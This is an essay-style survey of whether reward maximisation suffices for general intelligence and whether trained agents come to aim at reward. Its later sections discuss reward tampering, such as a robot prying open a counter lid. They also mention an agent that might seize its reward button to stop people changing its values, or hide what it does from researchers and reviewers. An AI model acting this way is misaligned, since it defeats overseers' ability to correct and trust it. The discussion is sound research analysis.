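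These examples count against wealth as the reward, but people might be maximising something else. Glukhov anticipates this reply and objects that one can keep adding to the innovator's reward, first a sense of calling and then personal fulfilment, until the theory fits whatever the innovator does. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about Skinner in 1959. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to suppose that the person was rewarded in the past for saying that word in response to some feature the painting has, and he would have supposed the same if the person had said "crooked".

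This is a serious problem for explaining human behaviour. It matters less for artificial learners because engineers write the reward function and can read it, so nobody has to infer AlphaZero's reward, for example, from its moves. A resemblance to behaviourism also doesn't by itself show that such a learner would fail.

Glukhov also argues that a robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. On this argument, someone has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, and that person supplies intelligence from outside. This weakens the claim that cleanliness requires tact with children, since a robot that has removed the children has no use for tact. It does not show that the robot would be unintelligent, because removing a family against its will might take a good deal of skill. Glukhov adds that real agents have several conflicting objectives,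 which raises the separate question of whether one number can combine them.

### Finding the first reward

Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, uses a simple example to show how slow trial and error can be. An agent that knows nothing has to answer sums by choosing symbols. It types nonsense for millions of turns, losing a point each time, until it happens to type "3" in reply to "What is 2 + 1?" It takes billions more turns to work out what the environment rewards.

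Longer answers make this far worse. With 30 keys, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible answers of 20 characters. If only one is right, an agent guessing a billion times a second would need about 11 trillion years on average to find it. Until then, every guess earns the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent need not rely on the reward alone. A value function turns one distant reward into many nearer signals, as with the bin robot. An agent can also learn by predicting its observations or by watching others. These are good replies and describe how successful systems work, but each relies on something besides the reward. An agent can learn to predict the tides without ever receiving a reward for a pebble, and an agent that watches a skilled person gains knowledge it did not have to discover.

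Evolution produced human intelligence, so it would be evidence that reward is enough if it counts as reward maximisation. *Reward is Enough* suggests treating reproductive success as the reward signal, but Alexander doubts that evolution fits the framework. Organisms receive no numerical reward, and there is no obvious way to choose one. For example, a mutation might bring many more offspring for several generations and then cause all of them to die in the first heat wave. Even if evolution does fit, it would show only that reward is enough for a whole population learning over hundreds of millions of years, which doesn't help much in predicting what one agent could learn.

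### Can reinforcement learning do reinforcement learning?

Alexander's main question is whether reward is enough for an agent to learn to design reinforcement learning agents, an ability that Silver and colleagues do not discuss. People can do this, so a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to do it too. If reward is enough for every human ability, there should be some environment in which an agent learns, from reward, to design good learning agents. If humans can design sufficiently good agents but those agents can never learn to do the same, reward is not enough for at least one human ability. If humans can't design such agents, reward might be enough in principle but useless as a plan for building general intelligence.

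Going through the abilities one at a time would never settle this. Once an agent has learned chess, one can ask whether an agent could learn to design agents that learn chess, and then whether an agent could learn to design the designers. Alexander therefore imagines an environment that rewards design in general. The agent must write a "child" agent in a fixed number of keystrokes, and it receives the child's rating as its reward. The number is fixed so that the agent can't get quick rewards by writing trivial children. In Alexander's illustration, the first valid child always takes the same action, and its parent receives a reward of 0.000000000013.

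The difficulty is in the rating. Υ would be a natural choice, but it can't be computed, and Alexander doubts that running current agents against approximations of it would lead to dramatic success. Someone might object that the agent could learn to design agents while pursuing some other reward, as the pebble collector might invent new technology. Alexander answers that we couldn't count on this, because a clever agent may find a way to skip the intermediate step.

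It now looks hard to maintain that computers will never master designing such agents, a claim Alexander suggested sceptics could fall back on after being wrong about chess and Go. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the difference. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

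AI systems trained partly by reward now help to build their successors. This partly answers whether machines can do such work, but Alexander asked whether an agent could learn to do it from reward. These systems don't settle that question, because they were first trained on a great deal of human writing about machine learning.

### Predicting text as a rival source of ability

Language models got much of their breadth from predicting text. Pre-training adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, called the log loss:

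L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next, and p is the probability the network gave it after seeing the earlier tokens. A probability of one half adds 1 to the loss, and a probability of one eighth adds 3. A network has to predict chess commentaries, legal arguments, computer programs and exam answers well to keep the total low across a large part of the internet. As in the argument about pebbles, one objective in a rich setting requires many abilities, but here the objective is to predict text, not to maximise reward.

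The hypothesis would lose most of its content if its defenders counted a low loss as a kind of reward. A network in pre-training is shown the right answer every time and its guesses do not change the text, whereas a reward maximiser's actions affect what it sees next and no one shows it what the best action would have been. *Reward is Enough* itself distinguishes reward maximisation from optimisation in general by the agent's interaction with its environment. Counting the internet as part of the environment does not help much either. An agent in a library might learn to read because reading brought it more pebbles, but a language model learned to predict text because its developers trained it to do that.

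Theory gives some support to text prediction as a route to general ability. AIXI consists of a universal predictor with a planner on top, and Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that most of the burden can in principle be moved from the planner to the predictor. They regard pre-training a very large network as a rough, limited way to approximate that ideal predictor. On their account, a general agent would still need a way to plan and choose actions, and how far language models learn this from further training on reward is an open question.

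Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction is insufficient for general intelligence because a predictor has no principle for choosing actions. This has held up only in part. Human text is full of people choosing actions, so a network that continues the text can produce a sensible plan or a working program without being rewarded for one. They also predicted that a system trained on human data would be limited to what people already know how to do, and would need to interact with the world to discover anything new. Recent mathematics is a good place to look for such discoveries.

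### The evidence in late 2026

Genewein and colleagues list several of the year's results, including a proof produced by AI runs that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. No system could have copied these proofs from its training text.

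Reward has probably contributed a good deal to such results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Pre-training also helps the learner earn its first reward. A model that already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can produce a success for the learning algorithm to reinforce within hours, whereas typing at random would take billions of years.

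Progress is more uneven on tasks whose results no program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They describe these results as the first of a series that they plan to repeat with better models. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's summary. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that measuring what models can do is becoming more difficult.

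If reward for one thing readily produced ability at everything else, we might expect training on checkable mathematics to have closed more of this gap. That it hasn't is some evidence against a broad spillover from the rewards developers use today. It is weak evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns rich environments. Mathematics problems are very different, because an agent can solve them without persuading anyone or noticing changes in its surroundings.

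The results of 2026 support the more modest claim that reward can improve a broadly capable model well beyond what it learned from text, at least where answers can be checked. They don't show whether reward is enough by itself, because all of these systems were first trained to predict text. They do make it doubtful that reward is the only practical source of broad ability. A proper test would take a learner with no training on text, give it one simple reward and a long life among other agents, and see whether it learned to talk. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton argue for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, but such an agent would not settle the question if it began as a language model.

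## Whether one number can express what a general agent wants

The claim that reward is enough for intelligence is separate from the claim that reward can express any goal. A learner might become generally intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward could express some other goals. Richard Sutton stated the second claim, known as the reward hypothesis, in 2004. According to this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

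*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the hypothesis's importance using the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research: the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy's definition and Sutton's hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. But if some goals cannot be expressed as reward, a designer could want things from a machine and have no way to specify them.

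### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues sought exactly the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, in order. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Four of the five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s.

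The first is completeness, which requires that, given any two histories, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between careers in nursing and carpentry may do neither. If she found them equally good, an extra £10 a year for nurses would make her prefer nursing. She has no ranking of the two if she still prefers neither after the raise.

Transitivity rules out going round in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice has to prefer tea to juice.

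Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when the chance of getting each one falls by the same proportion. Suppose a person prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. She should still prefer the first offer if each has only a one-in-four chance of going ahead. Many people then switch to the second, because a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 seems almost as likely to pay out as a 25 per cent chance of £3,000.

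Continuity requires that if an agent prefers milk with breakfast to no milk, and no milk to death, then some gamble between milk and death is exactly as good to it as no milk. People accept some risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy milk, so this requirement is less absurd than it sounds.

Bowling and colleagues added the fifth condition, which concerns time. If the same experience, say an hour on a train, comes before each of two possible evenings, it may weaken the preference between them by some factor γ, but it can't reverse the preference, and the factor has to be the same whichever evenings they are. A person who likes variety breaks this condition, because they prefer curry to pasta for dinner after a pasta lunch, but pasta to curry after a curry lunch.

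Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there is a reward function r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step of a history, h is the rest of it, and u is the value of the whole. The agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has a higher expected u. The discount may differ from step to step, which lets the theorem cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

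The first four conditions guarantee that every history has a value, so one can define the reward for each step as the rise in value it brings. But working out that reward may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient method for constructing it from the preferences. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find a good policy or care about the reward signal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent. Doubling every reward would leave those preferences unchanged.

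Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often break the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can meet these conditions even if the person pursuing it behaves erratically. This reply is fair when people make mistakes they would be glad to correct, but it is less convincing when someone understands the independence condition, looks again at the two pairs of offers, and makes the same choices.

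### Two rooms and two actions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. If the reward depends only on Bob's position and his latest move, for example, Alice can't get him to choose any direction he likes on a grid and keep moving that way.

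Two states and two actions are enough to produce the problem. Suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and in each room it can sweep or mop. Its owner doesn't mind which, as long as it treats both floors the same way. Sweeping both is acceptable and so is mopping both, but the two mixed policies are not. (Abel and colleagues' version asks for a different action in each state, and the reasoning is the same.)

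Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Since sweeping both floors and mopping both floors are each optimal, sweeping and mopping must both be best actions in each room. A robot that sweeps the kitchen and mops the hall therefore also follows an optimal policy, although the owner wanted to rule it out.

Letting the acceptable policies score slightly differently doesn't help. If K is what the kitchen contributes to the return and H is what the hall contributes, then

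[K(sweep) + H(sweep)] + [K(mop) + H(mop)] = [K(sweep) + H(mop)] + [K(mop) + H(sweep)]

The two acceptable policies together earn exactly as much as the two mixed ones, so they can't both come out ahead of both.

Adding the robot's last action to the state solves this problem. The owner can then give a reward of 1 when the robot repeats its last action and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. At a γ of 0.9, a robot that always sweeps earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and so does one that always mops. A robot that sweeps the kitchen and mops the hall earns nothing. The reward depends only on the current state and action, but there are now four states instead of two.

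Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth condition, because the better way to clean the hall depends on what the robot has just done in the kitchen. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an earlier work on planning, gives an algorithm that does this kind of conversion automatically for many rewards that depend on the past. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that "reward machines" can also handle a two-state task of this type. A reward machine is a small program that tracks which stage the agent has reached and picks the reward to match, which supplies the missing memory in another form.

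### Putting hunger into the state

The same method works for rewards that seem to change. Food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, so a reward function that depended only on the food would have to change several times a day. If the state includes hunger, one function covers both cases.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the meeting of bodily needs. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* sets out the formula. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state H and its ideal state, and the reward for taking in an amount K is the fall in that distance:

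r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal's ideal energy level is 100 units, a meal supplies 30, and the reward is the amount by which the meal reduces the animal's distance from the ideal. For an animal at 60, the meal cuts the distance from 40 to 10, for a reward of 30. For an animal at 95, it raises the distance from 5 to 25, for a reward of −20. The same reward function therefore makes the meal attractive to the first animal and unpleasant to the second. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable, though only experiments on appetites such as those for food and salt can show whether animals work this way.

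The bin robot's old and new rules fit the same pattern, since together they make a single fixed function of the date, the item and the bin. Variation in rewards alone therefore does not refute reward maximisation, and the third premise of the central argument does not give the argument the support it needs.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a less obvious case. An agent can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. The total discounted value is 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing two days first. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the same calculation applies tomorrow, so it puts off work again and ends up playing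 forever, which is worth only 1.00.

Pitis proves that, under some conditions that look mild, no Markov reward on the original states can combine goals with different discounts. Adding one number per goal to the state, to track how far that goal's weight has shrunk since the first day, is enough to fix this. On the second day, play then counts for 0.25 and work for 0.27, so the agent works as planned.

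### Where the rewriting fails

The date could go into the reward function only because the makers had already chosen the new rule. If they haven't, they can include the rule itself in the state and have the agent maximise its score under whatever rule is in force. That function is also fixed, but the agent that maximises it is the standard agent of Everitt and colleagues, which has a reason to rewrite the rule. By contrast, an agent that judges the future by its current rule will rank the same futures in a different order once the rule changes, and no single function of histories can give both rankings.

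People sometimes seem to change in this second way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to lose them, and who signs a document now so that his older self will find it hard to keep the land he is due to inherit. He is trying to defeat a goal he expects to have later. By contrast, a person who has just eaten and still buys food for tomorrow's dinner has one standing concern that covers later hunger.

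Memory is a more practical limit. A robot with two actions has over a million possible action sequences after 20 steps. If the reward depends on the whole sequence, the robot will almost never meet the same situation twice, and Abel and colleagues doubt that a learner could reasonably cope with such rewards. The learner also has to perceive whatever goes into the state. The owner's reward for consistency would seem random to a cleaning robot with no record of its last action.

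Also, adding to the state repairs only the fifth condition. Suppose the bin robot can work in three styles, and its owner wants it to bin as many items as possible while averaging no more than one breakage a day.

| Style | Items a day | Breakages a day | Score at a fine of 10 per breakage | Fine of 30 | Fine of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Medium | 60 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
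| Careful | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The owner prefers medium to fast, because fast breaks too much. Suppose the robot now tosses a coin each morning and works carefully on heads. If it works at medium speed on tails, it averages 50 items and half a breakage. If it works fast on tails, it averages 70 items and exactly one breakage, which is within the limit. The owner now prefers fast to medium, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

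No fine for breakages expresses this goal. The robot should always be fast if the fine is below 30 and always careful if it is above 30. At exactly 30, the coin-tossing robot does as well as any other, but so does one that is fast every day and breaks two things a day.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the drives of living things are constraints of this sort. They accept that the state can include shifting priorities, but they see an animal's need to keep its temperature and acidity within limits as different from maximising something. Their argument works only if the limit applies to an average or a probability, as in their example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. An animal that overheats dies whatever its average temperature, so that limit applies at every moment, and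 a large penalty for crossing it is an ordinary reward.

Similarly, a Markov reward can express some kinds of caution about risk but not others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An agent that maximised the expected square root of its total would make this choice, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. A Markov reward can express that goal if the state includes the running total. Including the total doesn't help with the preference for a certain £3,000 that disappears when both offers become unlikely, because that preference violates independence.

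Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. A designer who knows a house could mark every place a robot can't return from and penalise the robot for going there, but those marks would be wrong in the next house. Similarly, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This limitation matters more for a general agent than for a board-game program, because a general agent is supposed to work in places its designers have never seen.

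### What the claim still rules out

If the state may include anything, the claim that an agent maximises reward risks becoming empty. Skalse and Abate point out that any fixed, deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. By that standard, a robot that drops everything into the nearest bin out of habit is maximising a reward for doing so. Glukhov's complaint about the innovator, whose reward grows to fit whatever the innovator does, applies here too.

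The claim has content again if someone fixes the function and its variables before looking at the behaviour. The energy formula predicts that an animal at 60 will work for the meal and an animal at 95 will avoid it, and either prediction could fail. Skalse and Abate suggest another way to make the claim stricter, by requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly and not only pick out the best one. Their reason is that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so a designer needs the reward to rank mediocre policies correctly too.

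Even then, a successful rewriting makes the agent a reward maximiser only in the sense in which a lookup table can be one.

### Several rewards kept apart

*Reward is Enough* allows for many objectives by letting a single reward represent "weighted combinations" of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, would instead give the agent a vector, a list of separate numbers, such as one for items binned and one for breakages. The agent, or someone overseeing it, then decides how to trade off the objectives.

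The three cleaning styles illustrate their mathematical reason. Medium is the best style for an owner who will accept one breakage on any given day but never two, yet no fine makes medium score highest. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that vector rewards can express more. For any set of deterministic policies, including the two acceptable ones in the two-room example, some vector reward can mark out that set.

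A defender of the single number can reply that it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the state records the day's breakages, the owner can deduct 1,000 for the second one. Fast then scores −900, medium 60 and careful 40, so one number now captures the trade-off. Strict priorities are harder to express in one number. If no quantity of binned cans could make up for the slightest extra risk to a child, the owner's preferences violate continuity. Vamplew and colleagues cite such priorities as something a single number can't represent, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for them. In practice, though, a very large penalty will often lead to the same behaviour.

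Vamplew and colleagues answer that priorities change. Suppose the fine was 10 when the robot was learning, and the owner then buys crystal glasses and raises it to 50. A robot that has learned only the total scores for its three styles, 80, 50 and 40, can't update them because it has no record of how much the breakages took off each one. A robot with separate predictions can recalculate the scores as 0, 10 and 40, and it becomes careful at once. A robot with a single reward could be equally flexible if the fine were included in the state and the robot were trained on many different fines. Both methods require someone to have foreseen that breakages should be counted.

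They also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This argument is weaker, because including hunger in the state lets the weights change with it, and Pitis's extra numbers handle the different time scales. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one number might develop several internal rewards, much as evolution gave animals hunger and thirst because these helped them reproduce. But they think it more practical to build in separate rewards from the start.

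Their remaining argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. An agent with separate rewards could tell its overseers which trade-off it had made, and they could correct it without retraining the agent. The agent could also recognise when a trade-off was new to it. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and the AI tries to stop the line and call someone.

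These are good reasons for building machines this way, but they don't show that a machine with a single reward would lack general intelligence. If anything, the machine in the paperclip story has general intelligence. Separate rewards also don't guarantee safety. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people reviewing it.

### Reward as one language for goals

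Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that shape the field. They would entirely drop the other two, which are modelling environments instead of agents and treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has found a solution. They recommend only more care with the reward hypothesis, and they concede that it hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis.

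Their main concern is completeness. It may make no sense to ask whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, or how much happiness is worth a given amount of justice, unless one says in what respect. A designer who writes a reward function covering two such goods has set an exchange rate between them, perhaps without noticing. Abel is also an author of the theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the two works complement each other, since designers can use the theorem to see what they give up by using a reward.

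Hamidi and Deacon add an evolutionary argument against completeness. Grass and grasshoppers both flourish, each in its own niche, and there is no fact about which is better. But this doesn't show that any one animal has incomplete preferences, because animals don't choose their species. The nurse who might have been a carpenter is a better example. She will take one job or the other, but her choice won't show that she ranked them.

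By 2026 Abel and Ho were treating reward as one of several languages for stating goals, each with its own strengths. Markov rewards make planning efficient, because an agent can work backwards from the value of later situations. Constraints and temporal logic, a notation for requirements like "eventually" and "always", can express goals that Markov rewards can't. Even when two statements describe nearly the same goal, one can be more useful than the other. Someone who wants to eat out less may find it easier to plan to cook at home more, because thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

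A reward maximiser could still work towards a goal that no reward expresses, as a means to something else. For example, a cleaning contractor who cares only about money can keep average breakages below one a day if the client inspects the records and pays accordingly. So the limits on what reward can express do not prevent such an agent from being general. But an agent whose own deepest preferences break the five conditions, as the nurse's may, is not a reward maximiser in the theorem's sense. Some theorists argue that such an agent's preferences would come to meet the conditions as it became more capable.

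## Whether a trained agent aims at reward

Even when a reward function expresses a goal perfectly, an agent trained on it may end up pursuing something else. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is the normal outcome, and that training a neural network on reward will not usually produce an agent that values the reward signal above everything else. Many specialists think it will. When Turner raised the point after a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Bengio disagreed.

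If Turner is right, training seldom produces a reward maximiser. The first premise of the central argument, that a reward maximiser subordinates everything it does to one fixed target, would then apply to few real systems.

### Turner's argument

Turner begins with someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". These thoughts and decisions become more likely to recur in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes keener on going out for pizza but not on reward itself.

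The person might instead have been thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry. Reward would then have strengthened that thought, and after enough repetitions the person might come to care about reward itself. Turner accepted that this can happen. But the most direct route to it starts with someone who already makes decisions for the sake of reward, and Turner saw no reason to expect that of a network early in training.

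Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes it sound obvious that a trained agent would aim at it. Suppose a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens what the robot's network was doing at the time, which was mostly recognising and moving rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, just as learning that a pill would make you love taking pills gives you no reason to swallow one.

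A robot that cares about clean floors even has a reason to leave the button alone. It can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, until the robot cared about the button and left the rubbish on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason. For example, someone who cares about their dog doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a drug.

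This last step would preserve whatever values the agent acquired first, even a desire for reward. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of an AI's reach until it can foresee the effects, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. The step also doesn't show that the button is safe, because, as Turner's colleague Quintin Pope points out, the robot might still want to control it to stop people from changing its values.

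Turner also claims that reward functions don't express how good outcomes are. For example, designers who give the football-playing agent a bonus for touching the ball don't value touches for their own sake. This claim is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because a reward function can represent someone's preferences mathematically while only determining how a network is adjusted during training.

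In November 2022 Turner corrected the original essay's claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this isn't always true. The algorithm makes the rewarded action more likely in similar situations, but it may do this by building new connections in the network instead of strengthening the ones that produced the action.

### The update for two actions

A small calculation shows what reward does in a policy-gradient method. Suppose the robot sees a can and has two options, to bin it or to roll past. The policy gives each option a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities:

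p(bin) = e^s(bin) / (e^s(bin) + e^s(pass))

Here e is about 2.718. If both scores are 0, each option has a probability of 50 per cent. When the robot tries an option and receives a reward r, the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the scores like this:

- option tried: s increases by α × r × (1 − p)
- every other option: s decreases by α × r × p

In each line, p is that option's probability before the change, and α (alpha) is the step size. If α is 1 and the robot bins the can and gets a reward of 1, the score for binning rises to 0.5 and the score for rolling past falls to −0.5. The probability of binning becomes 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607), or about 73 per cent.

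Real systems take much smaller steps, and most subtract a baseline, such as the value function's prediction, from the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the same success would raise the probability to 62 per cent. Either way, the reward only determines how far the scores move, and the network doesn't have to receive it as an input.

Suppose the robot also has a third option, which is to prise open the lid and push the counter up by 10. At first it tries this once in a million steps. A single success would raise the option's probability to about 77 per cent under the same rule. But each can the robot bins makes it less likely to try the lid, even though it has learned nothing about lids, because binning becomes more likely and the probabilities have to add up to 1. The first can lowers the chance of trying the lid from 1 in a million to about 0.89 in a million.

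If the robot keeps getting a reward of 1 for each can and nothing for rolling past, it has about a 1 in 350 chance of trying the lid during its first million steps. It would need more than 100 billion steps, or over three centuries at ten steps a second, to have an even chance of trying it.

If a robot that plans for reward understands how the counter works, it can predict a reward of 10 for opening the lid and 1 for binning the can. It may then open the lid the first time it thinks of doing so, without first having opened it by chance. A planner that cares about clean floors makes the same prediction but still bins the can.

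### An experiment with rare actions

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured what happens to rare actions during training. They first trained small language models on 9 million written puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but occasionally the lock has been changed and only a hammer will work. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then trained the models further with a reward for winning.

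When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, the models learned it in 21 of 30 training runs. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Those 90 runs also reduced the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, much as binning cans makes the lid less likely.

But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. From the base model alone, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed. Their training method learns from groups of attempts at the same problem, and a run had an even chance of success if they expected about 35 of its groups to contain a win with the rare action.

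Another of their results complicates Turner's argument. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, and the habit carried over to that obstacle. So reward can encourage an action the learner has never taken if it strengthens a habit broad enough to include that action. Working out what earns a high score and then doing it could be such a habit.

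### Does selection for reward produce a desire for reward?

A common argument for expecting reward optimisers is that training favours policies that earn reward, so enough training will produce an agent that wants reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that humans want inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives. Evolution selected our ancestors for this fitness, but it produced people who care about food, friends and children and seldom think about their genes.

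This example refutes the general inference, but it is weaker evidence about what AI will do. Our distant ancestors couldn't have wanted to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text about graders, exams and rewards before its training on reward begins.

Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward. In a well-known case mentioned by Højmark and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run to the right.

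Training can distinguish between aiming at reward and aiming at something that usually accompanies it when the two don't always occur together. If the designers had moved the coin around during training, running to the right would have stopped working. When an agent is trained on hundreds of different tasks, the only thing the tasks have in common may be that something gives out a score.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy mathematical model in which an agent, on each attempt, either reasons about reward or goes straight to the task. Each approach improves with practice, some of the improvement carries over to similar environments, and training makes the more successful approach more common. As the number of environments grows, reasoning about reward can start out rarer and still take over, provided it is somewhat more successful at the start and carries over at least as well as task-specific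 skill.

These results come from simulations, and the model rests on some doubtful assumptions. One is that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. Readers also objected that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward, and that other skills, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more formal account of why traits spread during training. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

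Even varied training could favour other motives as much as a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives and doesn't regard the desire for reward as the most likely. The result may depend heavily on what the model does before training on reward starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common each behaviour is at that point, and how much advantage it has under the reward function, to predict how it will change. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the separate parts of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly illustrates how strategies that start ahead tend to pull further ahead.

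Selection can even favour behaviour that no reward-seeking individual would choose. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI system as a lineage of copies. People keep the copies whose actions they reward and discard the rest, and all copies face the same conditions in each round. Suppose people reward careful work in 70 per cent of rounds and fast work in 30 per cent. A copy that wanted the best chance of surviving the next round would always work carefully, but a lineage of such copies would die out the first time people rewarded fast work. If the survivors multiply between rounds, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when each copy works carefully 70 per cent of the time. Each copy then has a 58 per cent chance of surviving a round, compared with 70 per cent if it always worked carefully.

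Researchers also select among algorithms, dropping the ones that score badly. If a method keeps missing large rewards, they treat this as a fault and look for one that explores better. So the robot's failure to find the lid may be weak evidence about robots in ten years' time. However, researchers look at more than the score, so they would probably also drop a robot that raised its counter while rubbish piled up around it, unless it hid what it was doing.

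### What convergence theorems leave open

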